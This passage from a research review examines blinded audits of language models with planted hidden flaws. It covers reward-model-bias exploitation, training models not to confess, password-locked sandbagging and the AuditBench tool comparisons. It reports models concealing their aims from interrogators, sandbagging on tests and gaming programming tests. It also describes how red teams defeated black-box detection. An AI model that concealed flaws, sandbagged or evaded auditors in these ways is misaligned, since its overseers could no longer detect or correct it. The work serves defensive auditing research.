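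Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on documents describing the biases. Then they sampled several answers to each prompt, counted the biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to favour the answers with the highest counts over those with the lowest. They left five biases out of this second stage, so the model had read about them but had not been trained to exploit them. DPO made it exploit those five more often too, which suggests it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained to exploit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, made it exploit the five less often, though the team suspects that imperfect data filtering contributed.

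Another test gave weaker evidence of a general aim. The team put a news article about a new bias in the prompt and checked whether the model exploited the bias more when the article attributed it to a reward model than to, say, a mathematician. This gap grew by 11 percentage points during the training of Anthropic's version but barely grew in the copy. A blue team auditing the copy may therefore be looking for a collection of habits more than a goal.

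### Checking that the flaw is there

The red team has to measure how often the reaction appears with and without the trigger. Szablewski and colleagues used 435 prompts that contained the trigger and 1,000 general ones. On the general prompts, the models in their main results showed the reaction 0.14% of the time on average. If the rate had been much higher, anyone could have found the flaw by chatting with the models. The researchers also showed ordinary outputs to an AI investigator that did not know the flaw. The investigator usually learned almost nothing, and the researchers dropped a group of submarine models because it did better on them.

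Wang and colleagues think red teams should check much more than this, because training that installs a flaw can damage the rest of the model. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed reported how often the target behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. They recommend measuring conversational ability, general knowledge, whether a judge can tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, and whether changes in the model's activations reveal the flaw. In one released set of models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, the score for natural reasoning was only 47% of the original model's.

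Such damage can make a white-box tool look worse than it is. One tool, the logit lens, converts activations into the words they favour most. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the cake, food and submarine models, the logit lens revealed the flaw better in those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). But among their own models with the gender bias, a similar tool revealed less in those that conversed better. They acknowledge that these correlations don't show that the damage caused the difference.

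Their remedy is to blend the flawed model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The model is fully flawed at q = 1 and identical to the original at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, the flaw was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but it was too rare to count as installed at 0.6 and below. The model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered as q fell, so a red team can look for the lowest q that keeps the flaw.

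### Training the model not to admit it

Before its last stage of training, the copy of Anthropic's model did not hide its flaw well. When a user asked why it had written a figure in an odd format, it explained that reward models have biases and cited a study about them. Concealment training rewards a model more for answers that hide its flaw than for answers that reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with conversations in which another AI tried to get the model to admit the flaw.

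They then ran the interrogation 100 times in each of several settings. The model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret, and it still exploited the biases about as often as before. The red team always has to measure the exploitation rate again, since training the model not to confess could also weaken the flaw.

Less direct questioning also failed. With Anthropic's original, having the model write the user's side of a conversation had produced information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person had done so in 11.4%. With the copy, both methods produced almost none.

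Sheshadri and colleagues used a white-box method, an existing sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model, to examine the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them was also active wherever the target model exploited a bias, and on the documents that had taught it about the biases. But in the ordinary Llama model the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew about the hidden flaw when they looked. They did not run an audit, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

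### The traces that narrow training leaves

Most planted flaws come from narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about a single topic or behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that comparing a model's activations before and after this training can reveal what the new data were about.

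They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions in the text, they recorded the activations in the middle layer, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences. Although the text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, when they converted the average into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. They also used the average to steer a model trained to love cats. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

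The team then tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An investigator agent, an AI system that audits a model on its own, received these results and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A black-box agent could send fifty prompts to both models but had no access to their activations. A grader given the answer scored both agents' reports from 1 to 5.

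| Investigator | Broadly right (grade 2 or more) | Right in detail (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warned that such models may be unrealistic, even though these figures appear to strongly support claim (b), that internals reveal flaws which behavioural testing misses. They explained that every training document shares a topic, so the model can lower its error by representing "baking" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced that part of the activations with the original model's. The fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its training documents and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. They found few or no traces in models that had gone through broad chat training.

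They also found that mixing in unrelated text partly solved the problem. Even one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and at equal amounts no agent averaged above grade 2. But models sometimes absorbed the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The researchers advised red teams to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the flaw.

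### How much the training method matters

Szablewski and colleagues tested that advice as part of a larger experiment. A flaw that appears more often may be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until models with the same flaw showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of a reference model. The rates were roughly 30% of relevant answers for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. They point out that existing benchmarks, including AuditBench, a suite of 56 models with planted flaws, rarely do this.

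They trained 61 target models by applying seven methods to two small models with about a billion weights each. Three kinds of training (demonstrations, documents and DPO) were each used with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. The seventh, "integrated" method repeated a stage of the model's original training with some of the data altered to fit the flaw, which is closer to how a flaw might arise at a company. They also made 96 "students" by training a fresh model of the other type on answers from either a flawed model or a model instructed to act flawed.

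One of their four tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle answered questions about activations from prompts unrelated to the flaw, and an AI investigator that did not know the flaw tried to identify it from those answers.

| Target models | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
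| Integrated method only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

With a pass mark of 30%, the same tool would pass on the directly trained models and fail on their students, although both groups showed the flaws about equally often. The researchers suggest that a student is harder to interpret because it is trained only on its teacher's fairly natural answers, not on the odd data used to plant the flaw.

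Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the flaw harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the flaw harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a special reason, because it made the model's written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their medical models had almost no traces in the activations even before mixing, so mixing had little to remove.

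The training methods had no dependable ranking either. Their order changed with the flaw, the tool and the original model, although the integrated method was usually among the hardest. These differences do not seem to be due to chance, since retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order changed little. But Szablewski and colleagues used tiny models and harmless flaws, so their percentages may not hold for larger models or more serious flaws. They recommend testing each tool on models built in many different ways.

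### Clean models and false alarms

The blue team also needs models with nothing wrong with them, so that its false alarms can be counted. Suppose it examines ten flawed models and ten clean ones, and flags eight of the flawed ones and six of the clean ones. A flag is then only 1.33 times (0.8/0.6) as likely on a flawed model as on a clean one. If a new model has a 50% chance of being flawed, a flag raises that to 57%. If it has a 1% chance, a flag raises it to 1.3%. Somebody who flagged 14 of the 20 models at random would catch at least eight flawed ones about 31% of the time.

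With one false alarm instead of six, the ratio would be 8, and a flag would raise the probability that a model is flawed from 50% to 89%. A test without clean models could not distinguish these two auditors.

White-box tools badly need a check for false positives, because the logit lens produces a list of words for any model, and an investigator who expects a flaw can usually interpret those words as evidence of it. Szablewski and colleagues estimated how often this happens by running the judge for one flaw on models with a different flaw, such as checking how often it "found" submarines in a model that had only learned about cakes. Many of the logit lens results were no better than this baseline.

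A clean model must resemble the flawed ones in everything except the flaw. If the red team fine-tunes only the flawed models, the blue team may be detecting only the fine-tuning. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the flawed models deliberately underperformed on tests. The red team also supplied clean models, which had to score no more than five percentage points below the original models on every test in the game, and a referee checked them for suspicious signs. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, by Jordan and Joseph, reports that the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly.

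In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (titled *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* in the conference version), Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave every flawed model a clean twin. The blue team knows that exactly one model in each pair is flawed and has to pick it, so it gains nothing by flagging every model, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

In the first round, the models were small networks that sorted tiny images into ten classes. The red team added a red triangle to 20% of one twin's training images and labelled those images "truck". The twins' accuracy on normal images differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but the flawed twin classified images with the triangle as "truck" about 90% of the time.

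Adding random noise to the images and comparing the twins' performance identified the flawed one 58% of the time. Comparing which pixels influenced their outputs worked for 11 of 15 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The best method changed each image slightly in the direction that most increased a network's error, then compared how much each twin's performance fell. It was right 82% of the time, and 100% after a hint that trucks were overrepresented in the training data. But it never reconstructed the triangle, so the blue team knew which model was flawed but not what would trigger the flaw.

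Small networks like these take little compute to train, so researchers can build enough pairs to tell whether a method works or succeeded by chance. But tests on small networks can't show whether the method would work on a language model, let alone one that conceals an aim. Balappanawar and colleagues found few ways to transfer their methods to language models, where the blue team usually needed hints about the flaw. In one of those rounds, only the flawed twin contained extra components left over from fine-tuning, so the blue team could tell the twins apart immediately without learning anything about the flaw. Auditors of real models also don't usually have a clean twin for comparison.

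### The dispute over realism

Skeptics can therefore argue that planted flaws make the tools look better than they are. Some people who build such models agree. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) recall that Slocum wanted to test auditing methods on planted false facts, but the facts were so prominent that the problem became too easy. When colleagues examined the activations, the model seemed to be "thinking" about the facts before anyone had asked a relevant question.

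Optimists can answer that researchers can't score a blue team's report without a known flaw. If the team reports that a company's newest model has a hidden tendency to seek power, and nobody knows whether that is true, the report counts as neither a success nor a false alarm. Optimists can also question how much real training differs from the training that plants a flaw. One commenter on Cloud and Slocum's post claims that every method except pretraining on web text is narrow and causes the same problems in leading models. Cloud and Slocum suggest that a scheming model's aims might be prominent even in unrelated conversations, in which case a conspicuous planted flaw would be a fair imitation. That is possible, but the lack of traces after broad chat training suggests it would be unwise to count on it.

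The skeptics' objection applies much more when a tool passes the test than when it fails. If a tool can't find a flaw that narrow training has made conspicuous, it probably won't find one that ordinary training has spread thinly, unless the red team has damaged the model in a way that hides the flaw. Optimists should therefore worry that several tools struggled with the cake, food and submarine models, even when the tools could compare each model with its original.

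Integrated training and students make planted flaws less conspicuous while keeping a known answer. Researchers can also use flaws that nobody planned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in unrelated conversations and answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values, which they call "a coincidental discovery". Researchers can confirm such a behaviour by testing, keep the result secret and give the model to a blue team. The training is still narrow, though. Minder and colleagues included six models of this type, and in three of them the activation differences alone revealed the bad training data or the odd behaviour. CHIVE, a prediction test described in a later section, uses behaviours that occurred naturally.

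Researchers can only put an unplanned flaw in the answer key if somebody has already noticed it, usually in the model's behaviour. An audit that uses such flaws can show that white-box tools find real flaws, or find them faster, but it can't easily show that they find flaws the best behavioural testing would miss. The red team still has to plant flaws to test that.

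## Running a blinded audit with human teams

Once the red team has built its target models, investigators who don't know what is wrong with the models have to examine them. Anthropic ran such an audit in early 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute led another later that year. Optimists can cite the first and skeptics the second, but neither audit compared teams that had white-box tools with otherwise equal teams without them.

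### The procedure

The second audit, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, has the more careful rules, and anyone planning an audit could start from them:

- An information barrier separates the two sides. The blue team may not see the red team's plans or training data, and members who think they have learned something must report it. The organizers first played a trial game with easier models, partly to find leaks in the barrier.
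- The organizers write down what each team may do. A team might only be able to send prompts, or it might also read activations, search the training data, train the model further, or consult a model that it knows to be clean.
- The clock starts when the team receives the models. Teams can build and rehearse their methods beforehand, so the audit doesn't just measure who writes code fastest.
- The team submits a written answer, with its evidence, before anyone tells it whether it is right.
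- People who did not investigate score the answer against criteria set in advance.

The organizers also have to forbid shortcuts that real auditors would not have. The sandbagging blue team was not allowed to try to identify the public model each target came from, because it could then have compared the two models' scores. It was also not allowed to use differences between the five targets as evidence.

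Choosing the scorer is difficult. In Anthropic's audit, the red team graded the answers. It knew the truth better than anyone, but a red team may want its own model to look hard to audit. The sandbagging game used a referee, who also rated how clearly the evidence supported each accusation. A team always knows whether it has white-box tools, but the scorer doesn't need to. Someone else can delete every mention of methods from an answer before the scorer reads it.

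### Where the idea came from

Chris Olah's team at OpenAI was playing a version of this game by 2019. As Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, one researcher alters a network, for example, so that it labels any image containing both dogs and cats as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the images the network gets wrong.

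An audit under those rules can show that the tools are enough to find a flaw, but not that they add anything, because the auditor isn't allowed to try the obvious alternative. When Hubinger proposed a version for language models in 2021, he let the auditor run the model on any input. He wanted to see whether interpretability tools would prove useful even when the auditor had other options.

Stephen Casper's group at MIT turned the game into a public contest. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, which are hidden links between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an image classifier. One trojan made the network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. The researchers tested 16 tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the network. Even on images that contained the trigger, most of these tools struggled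 to beat a simple edge detector. Tools that create new images to provoke a given answer did better. People who were shown the results had to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the contest's challenges, which involved four more trojans whose triggers only the organizers knew. Five entries included a guess for each trigger, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Two entries correctly named all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. But every entrant had access to the network itself, so the contest could rank white-box tools against one another but couldn't show how an entrant would have done with only the network's outputs. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes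 a later contest with the same limitation. Its entrants knew the size of each trigger and had to reconstruct its shape.

### Anthropic's four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red team gave this model the hidden aim described in the last section, to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, including exploiting their 52 invented biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Hubinger called this "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

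Four teams then investigated the model. After an open-ended period, the organizers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to say that the model exploits systematic errors in reward models and include the full list.

VentureBeat reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data. All three succeeded. The fourth team had no training data and apparently no weights, so it had to rely on prompts, and it failed.

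All three successful teams relied on the training data, a very small part of which consisted of documents about the biases. Once a team had found these documents, it could read the list of biases in them or prompt the model for all the information it had about reward-model biases.

The teams got clues from behavioural attacks. They catalogued the model's odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate in it. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of its answer as a private note about what it should remember not to mention. To their surprise, the model sometimes completed the note by naming reward models.

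The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. A single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes by giving the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features they activated. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and for one feature, those texts were training documents about reward-model biases.

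This looked like reading a secret out of the model's activations. Anthropic then entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches a query. The search found the incriminating documents equally well without using the model's internals.

The SAE did better on a harder query. Auditors who search the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe that the model has written only find more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes that recipe concern reward-model biases. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features made the model add chocolate. This is the study's best evidence that examining internals adds something to searching the data, though it comes from follow-up work by people who already knew what the model was hiding.

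Three successes and one failure are weaker evidence that access matters than they seem. Suppose that access made no difference and that one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, because it was less skilled or less lucky. The chance that the failing team was the one with the least access would still be one in four, compared with certainty if access was decisive. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 4, which would raise a skeptic's credence that access was decisive from 20% to 50%.

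Even that 50% would apply only to the claim that weights and training data together help. Claim (b), that internals reveal flaws which behavioural testing misses, is about the weights alone, and the teams' route to the answer suggests that their success came mostly from the data. Anthropic calls the training data "crucial" and advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. It also says that the work so far doesn't show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

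### The sandbagging game

A model that sandbags hides abilities it has. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one blue team of three or four people had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The team did this twice, with five easy models in the trial game and five hard ones in the final game.

The red team gave each sandbagger a password. The model did badly without it and had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it on some test to prove that it had the ability.

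In the trial game, the blue team spent 40 person-hours and caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading its answers. It moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three clean models. For the final game, the red team worked much harder to hide the sandbaggers and make the clean models look guilty. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

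| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training the models | After training some of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, but sometimes changed language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
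| Yew | Clean copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After 160 hours, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team's only correct verdict was on Oak, and even there it gave its highest probability of sandbagging (92%) to a reasoning test that Oak was not sandbagging.

The Brier score, a simple way to grade such answers, is the average squared gap between each probability and the truth, counting a sandbagger as 1 and a clean model as 0. Lower is better. The blue team scored 0.63 before it could train the models and 0.45 afterwards, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

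The rules may have made the team's probabilities worse. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every clean model at most 50%, and the organizers think it exaggerated to have a chance. A team gets its best expected Brier score by reporting what it believes, so organizers who want honest probabilities should use that score or a similar one.

Most of the false alarms came from black-box methods. The blue team read transcripts, often with the help of AI agents, but Cedar had learned to imitate a small Llama model so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. One agent accused Baobab of keeping its accuracy close to 50% to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was the worst case. It was the same model the blue team had received as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made it look larger, so the team expected more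 from it and found its failures suspicious.

The blue team also tried many instructions, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagger's score would jump. But clean models often improved as much as Cedar did.

The white-box evidence was better, but the blue team barely used it. The team had trained probes to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. Probe scores were high on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. But double negatives also set off the probes. The red team had seen this happen before, so it had taught Baobab and Oak to use double negatives. The blue team noticed the effect but had no clean way to correct for it.

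An optimist can fairly count Cedar as a case where internals gave a correct warning that the outputs did not. The organizers think the probes would have improved the team's predictions somewhat if the team had trusted them. But an auditor needs a reason to trust a tool before knowing the answer, and part of a blinded audit's purpose is to measure whether the auditor has one. The rules also favoured the probes by letting the red team train its models against black-box detection but not white-box detection.

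Training worked best. The blue team trained a model on one correct solution to a test and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's did, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But Baobab, which was not sandbagging, gained 10 points on a science test, so the team still suspected it. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on a hacking challenge. It had correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging on those challenges, at 75%, but lowered that to 45% when training Oak on other tests didn't raise its scores on them. In the end, the team judged two of the five models correctly.

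Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to understand the weights it changes, so its success here doesn't support interpretability. It does suggest that sandbagging may be easier for developers to remove than to detect. A false alarm matters much less if the response is to train the model a little more.

After the game, both sides tried other methods, this time knowing the answers. Training on one hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 36 points. An SAE showed features related to hedging and programming errors in both sandbaggers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that these successes are not strong evidence that a blinded team would have won, and its contributors still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped.

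The ordinary Llama model shows why the warning is needed. Its most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything. A blinded team that saw this might well have accused a clean model, a mistake that people who already know which models are clean would not make. The risk grows with the number of features examined. If an auditor looks at twenty features, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking incriminating in a clean model, the auditor will find at least one such feature 64% of the time.

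With one blue team and ten models, the game can't provide reliable detection rates, and without a second team for comparison, it can't show what the probes added. Its clearest result is that a determined red team can defeat black-box testing. White-box tools might help where black-box testing fails, but this result isn't evidence that they do.

### What a decisive audit needs

A decisive audit has to vary access to the model's internals separately from access to its training data. This requires four groups of teams, with access to both, only the internals, only the training data, or neither. Anthropic's audit included only two of these groups.

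| | Without training data | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The one team that failed | Nobody |
| Prompts and internals | Nobody | The three teams that succeeded |

The uplift from internals is the difference between the two rows, and it may vary by column. The fastest team's SAE was useful because it led to training documents, so an SAE may help a team much less if it can't read those documents. This matters for policy because a developer's own auditors can search the training data, while outsiders may get only the weights.

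Each group needs several teams, and the organizers should assign teams to groups at random. If people choose for themselves, the best interpretability researchers will probably choose the group with access to model internals, and nobody could tell whether that group's results came from the researchers' skill or from the tools. The organizers should therefore recruit people who can use both kinds of method.

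The prompts-only group also has to be strong. It should include skilled jailbreakers and have as much time and computing power as the other groups, along with AI helpers that can write thousands of prompts. If it has the training data, it should also have semantic search. In the automated audits of *AuditBench* (2026), the AI investigator did best with black-box tools, so a weak prompts-only group would make access to internals look more useful than it is.

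The teams need many different target models, including some with no planted flaws. The public copy of Anthropic's model that Sheshadri and colleagues released is of limited use here, because human auditors may have already read about its flaws. A red team could use the same recipe to plant a new set of biases. Even a perfectly run audit would not show whether the uplift carries over from planted flaws to natural ones, which *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls unclear.

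### How many audits it would take

Suppose that teams find the flaw in 40% of audits without internals (p₁) and in 70% with them (p₂). A standard formula gives the number of audits needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 39 audits per group. More exact versions of the formula give 42 to 49 per group, so the whole experiment needs roughly 84 to 98 audits.

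Optimists and skeptics might settle for fewer teams, since they mainly need a likelihood ratio. The table below compares the claim that access to internals raises the success rate from 40% to 70% with the claim that the rate is 55% in both groups. The last two columns assume observed rates of 40% and 70%.

| Audits in each group | Chance of detecting the difference | Likelihood ratio | Skeptic who starts at 20% |
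|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 20 | 48% | 6.3 | 61% |
| 30 | 65% | 16 | 80% |
| 42 | 80% | 48 | 92% |

With ten audits in each group, four successes in one and seven in the other would look impressive but leave the skeptic doubtful. Reaching the ratio of 16 that brings a skeptic to the optimist's starting point takes about thirty audits in each group. These ratios only concern whether internals helped with the models in the audit. When judging the wider claim about flaws that nobody planted, both sides still have to allow for the excuses they agreed on beforehand.

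The labour is manageable, at roughly a year and a half of one person's work. The sandbagging team's first 160 hours covered five models, or 32 hours each, and at that rate 84 audits would take about 2,700 person-hours. Finding 84 separate teams would be harder, since teams of three would require 252 qualified researchers.

Fourteen teams could complete 84 audits if each examined six models, three with access to internals and three without. Each team's results with internals could then be compared with its own results without them, so differences in skill between teams would largely cancel out. No team could see the same model twice, and the organizers would have to randomize the order because teams get better as they learn a red team's habits. The organizers would also need a variety of models, since 84 audits of only two models would reveal little about others.

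If the organizers spread the 84 audits evenly over the four groups, 42 would include access to internals and 42 would not, which is enough to estimate the average uplift. Finding out whether the uplift depends on having the training data would take about four times as many audits, even if that dependence were as large as the uplift itself.

Human teams can't run enough audits to detect small uplifts. If access to a model's internals raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, which a developer might still find well worth having, detecting the difference would take about 390 audits in each group. Only AI investigators could plausibly run that many.

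## Repeating the audit with AI agents to measure what each tool adds

AI agents make large audits affordable, and they can start each audit with no memory of the last one. A human team that has found a flaw already knows what to look for, so it can't repeat the search fairly with a different tool, and researchers have to compare different teams or different models. An investigator agent can audit the same model sixteen times with a tool and sixteen times without it. If nothing else changes, the difference in its success rate shows how much the tool helps, apart from random variation.

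*AuditBench* measured uplift this way for twelve tools. The first attempt had a bug in the training data for some target models, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, so the models learned to invent replies from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran every experiment again. Being able to repeat the audits is another advantage of using agents, because human teams would already have known the flaws they were looking for. The results below come from the corrected models.

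### How AuditBench works

The benchmark covers 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular contexts, as when a model favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers made 56 target models by planting each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They trained the model on either demonstrations or documents, then used either a milder or a stronger method to train it not to confess. The milder method trains the model only on answers that reveal nothing. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also uses confessions as examples to avoid. The models needed this second stage because those trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before it, according to the *AuditBench* announcement.

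The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk with the target and write the target's standing instructions, and in most audits it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of tool and target, or 896 for each tool.

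Three of the black-box tools change how the target produces text. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each also comes in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs them and gives the agent the results. The last black-box tool is a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that puts models in risky scenarios.

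The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logit lens, an activation oracle and two steering vectors. One vector was meant to make the target more honest, and the other imitated the effect of a prefill that draws out confessions.

### What the tools added

| Tool added to conversation | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
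| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

No white-box tool did as well overall as the three scaffolded ones. Whether white-box tools helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Target models | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
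|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment training | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations, milder concealment training | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points worse than conversation alone |
| Demonstrations, KTO | 3.8 points worse than conversation alone |

Honesty steering pulls these averages down. It lowered the agent's score by 11 points on the easiest group of models, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 11 points on average there. Across all 56 models, those four raised it by about 3 points. The averages without honesty steering are fairer to white-box methods, since an auditor would leave out a tool that lowers the score. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, far above the four tools' average of roughly 51%.

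The 86.6% gives skeptics only limited support, because text completion asks the target to continue a document, and these targets had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool also reached 82.6% on the document-trained models with KTO. Its overall average of 58.0% implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with KTO, no tool of either type beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, so the experiment gives neither side a method worth recommending for those models.

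Results for single behaviours show why an average can mislead. One planted behaviour was skepticism about AI regulation. On the easiest version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, in 8 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 audits with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion. No white-box tool helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found that favouritism in 15 of 16 audits on one version and 14 on another, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

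### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

The researchers also tested each tool without an agent. They showed the tool's outputs to a judge that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether any output revealed it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time.

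Other tools misled the agent. Under honesty steering, targets often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating those confessions. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

The agent could also see the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who already knew the answer would immediately recognize those features as a clue.

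This affects how to read other interpretability results. Szablewski and colleagues, for instance, scored the logit lens by how much probability it gave to relevant words, so no investigator had to work out what the words meant. Their score for activation oracles depended on an investigator naming the flaw, so it is much better evidence of whether a tool would help an auditor.

In *AuditBench*, activation oracles tied with prefill-based steering as the strongest white-box tools, each beating plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that oracles do not yet clearly help agents. An oracle may also fail to report information that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on the activations of models that were hiding a secret word. This training can cause an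 oracle to miss the word it should report.

### Fourteen behaviours are a small sample

With 896 audits per tool, the results look precise. The usual formula gives the 35.5% success rate a standard error of

√(0.355 × 0.645 / 896) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. This would be right if every audit involved a new flaw, but there were only 14. Using conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. If success rates differ between behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 points, which seems plausible given those two, the standard error for flaws in general is 35/√14, or about 9 points.

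Comparing two tools on the same behaviours removes some of this uncertainty, but the uplift also varies between behaviours. Petri's transcripts raised the number of successful audits from 17 to 41 on the deferring habit and lowered it from 60 to 37 on animal welfare. If uplift has a standard deviation of 25 points between behaviours, the standard error of its average over 14 behaviours is about 6.7 points. The white-box tools' average gain on the easiest models is also 6.7 points, so a different choice of 14 behaviours could easily have erased it. Scaffolded text completion's overall gain of 22.5 points is more than three times the standard error, and would still be about twice the standard error if that tool's uplift had a standard deviation of 40 points.

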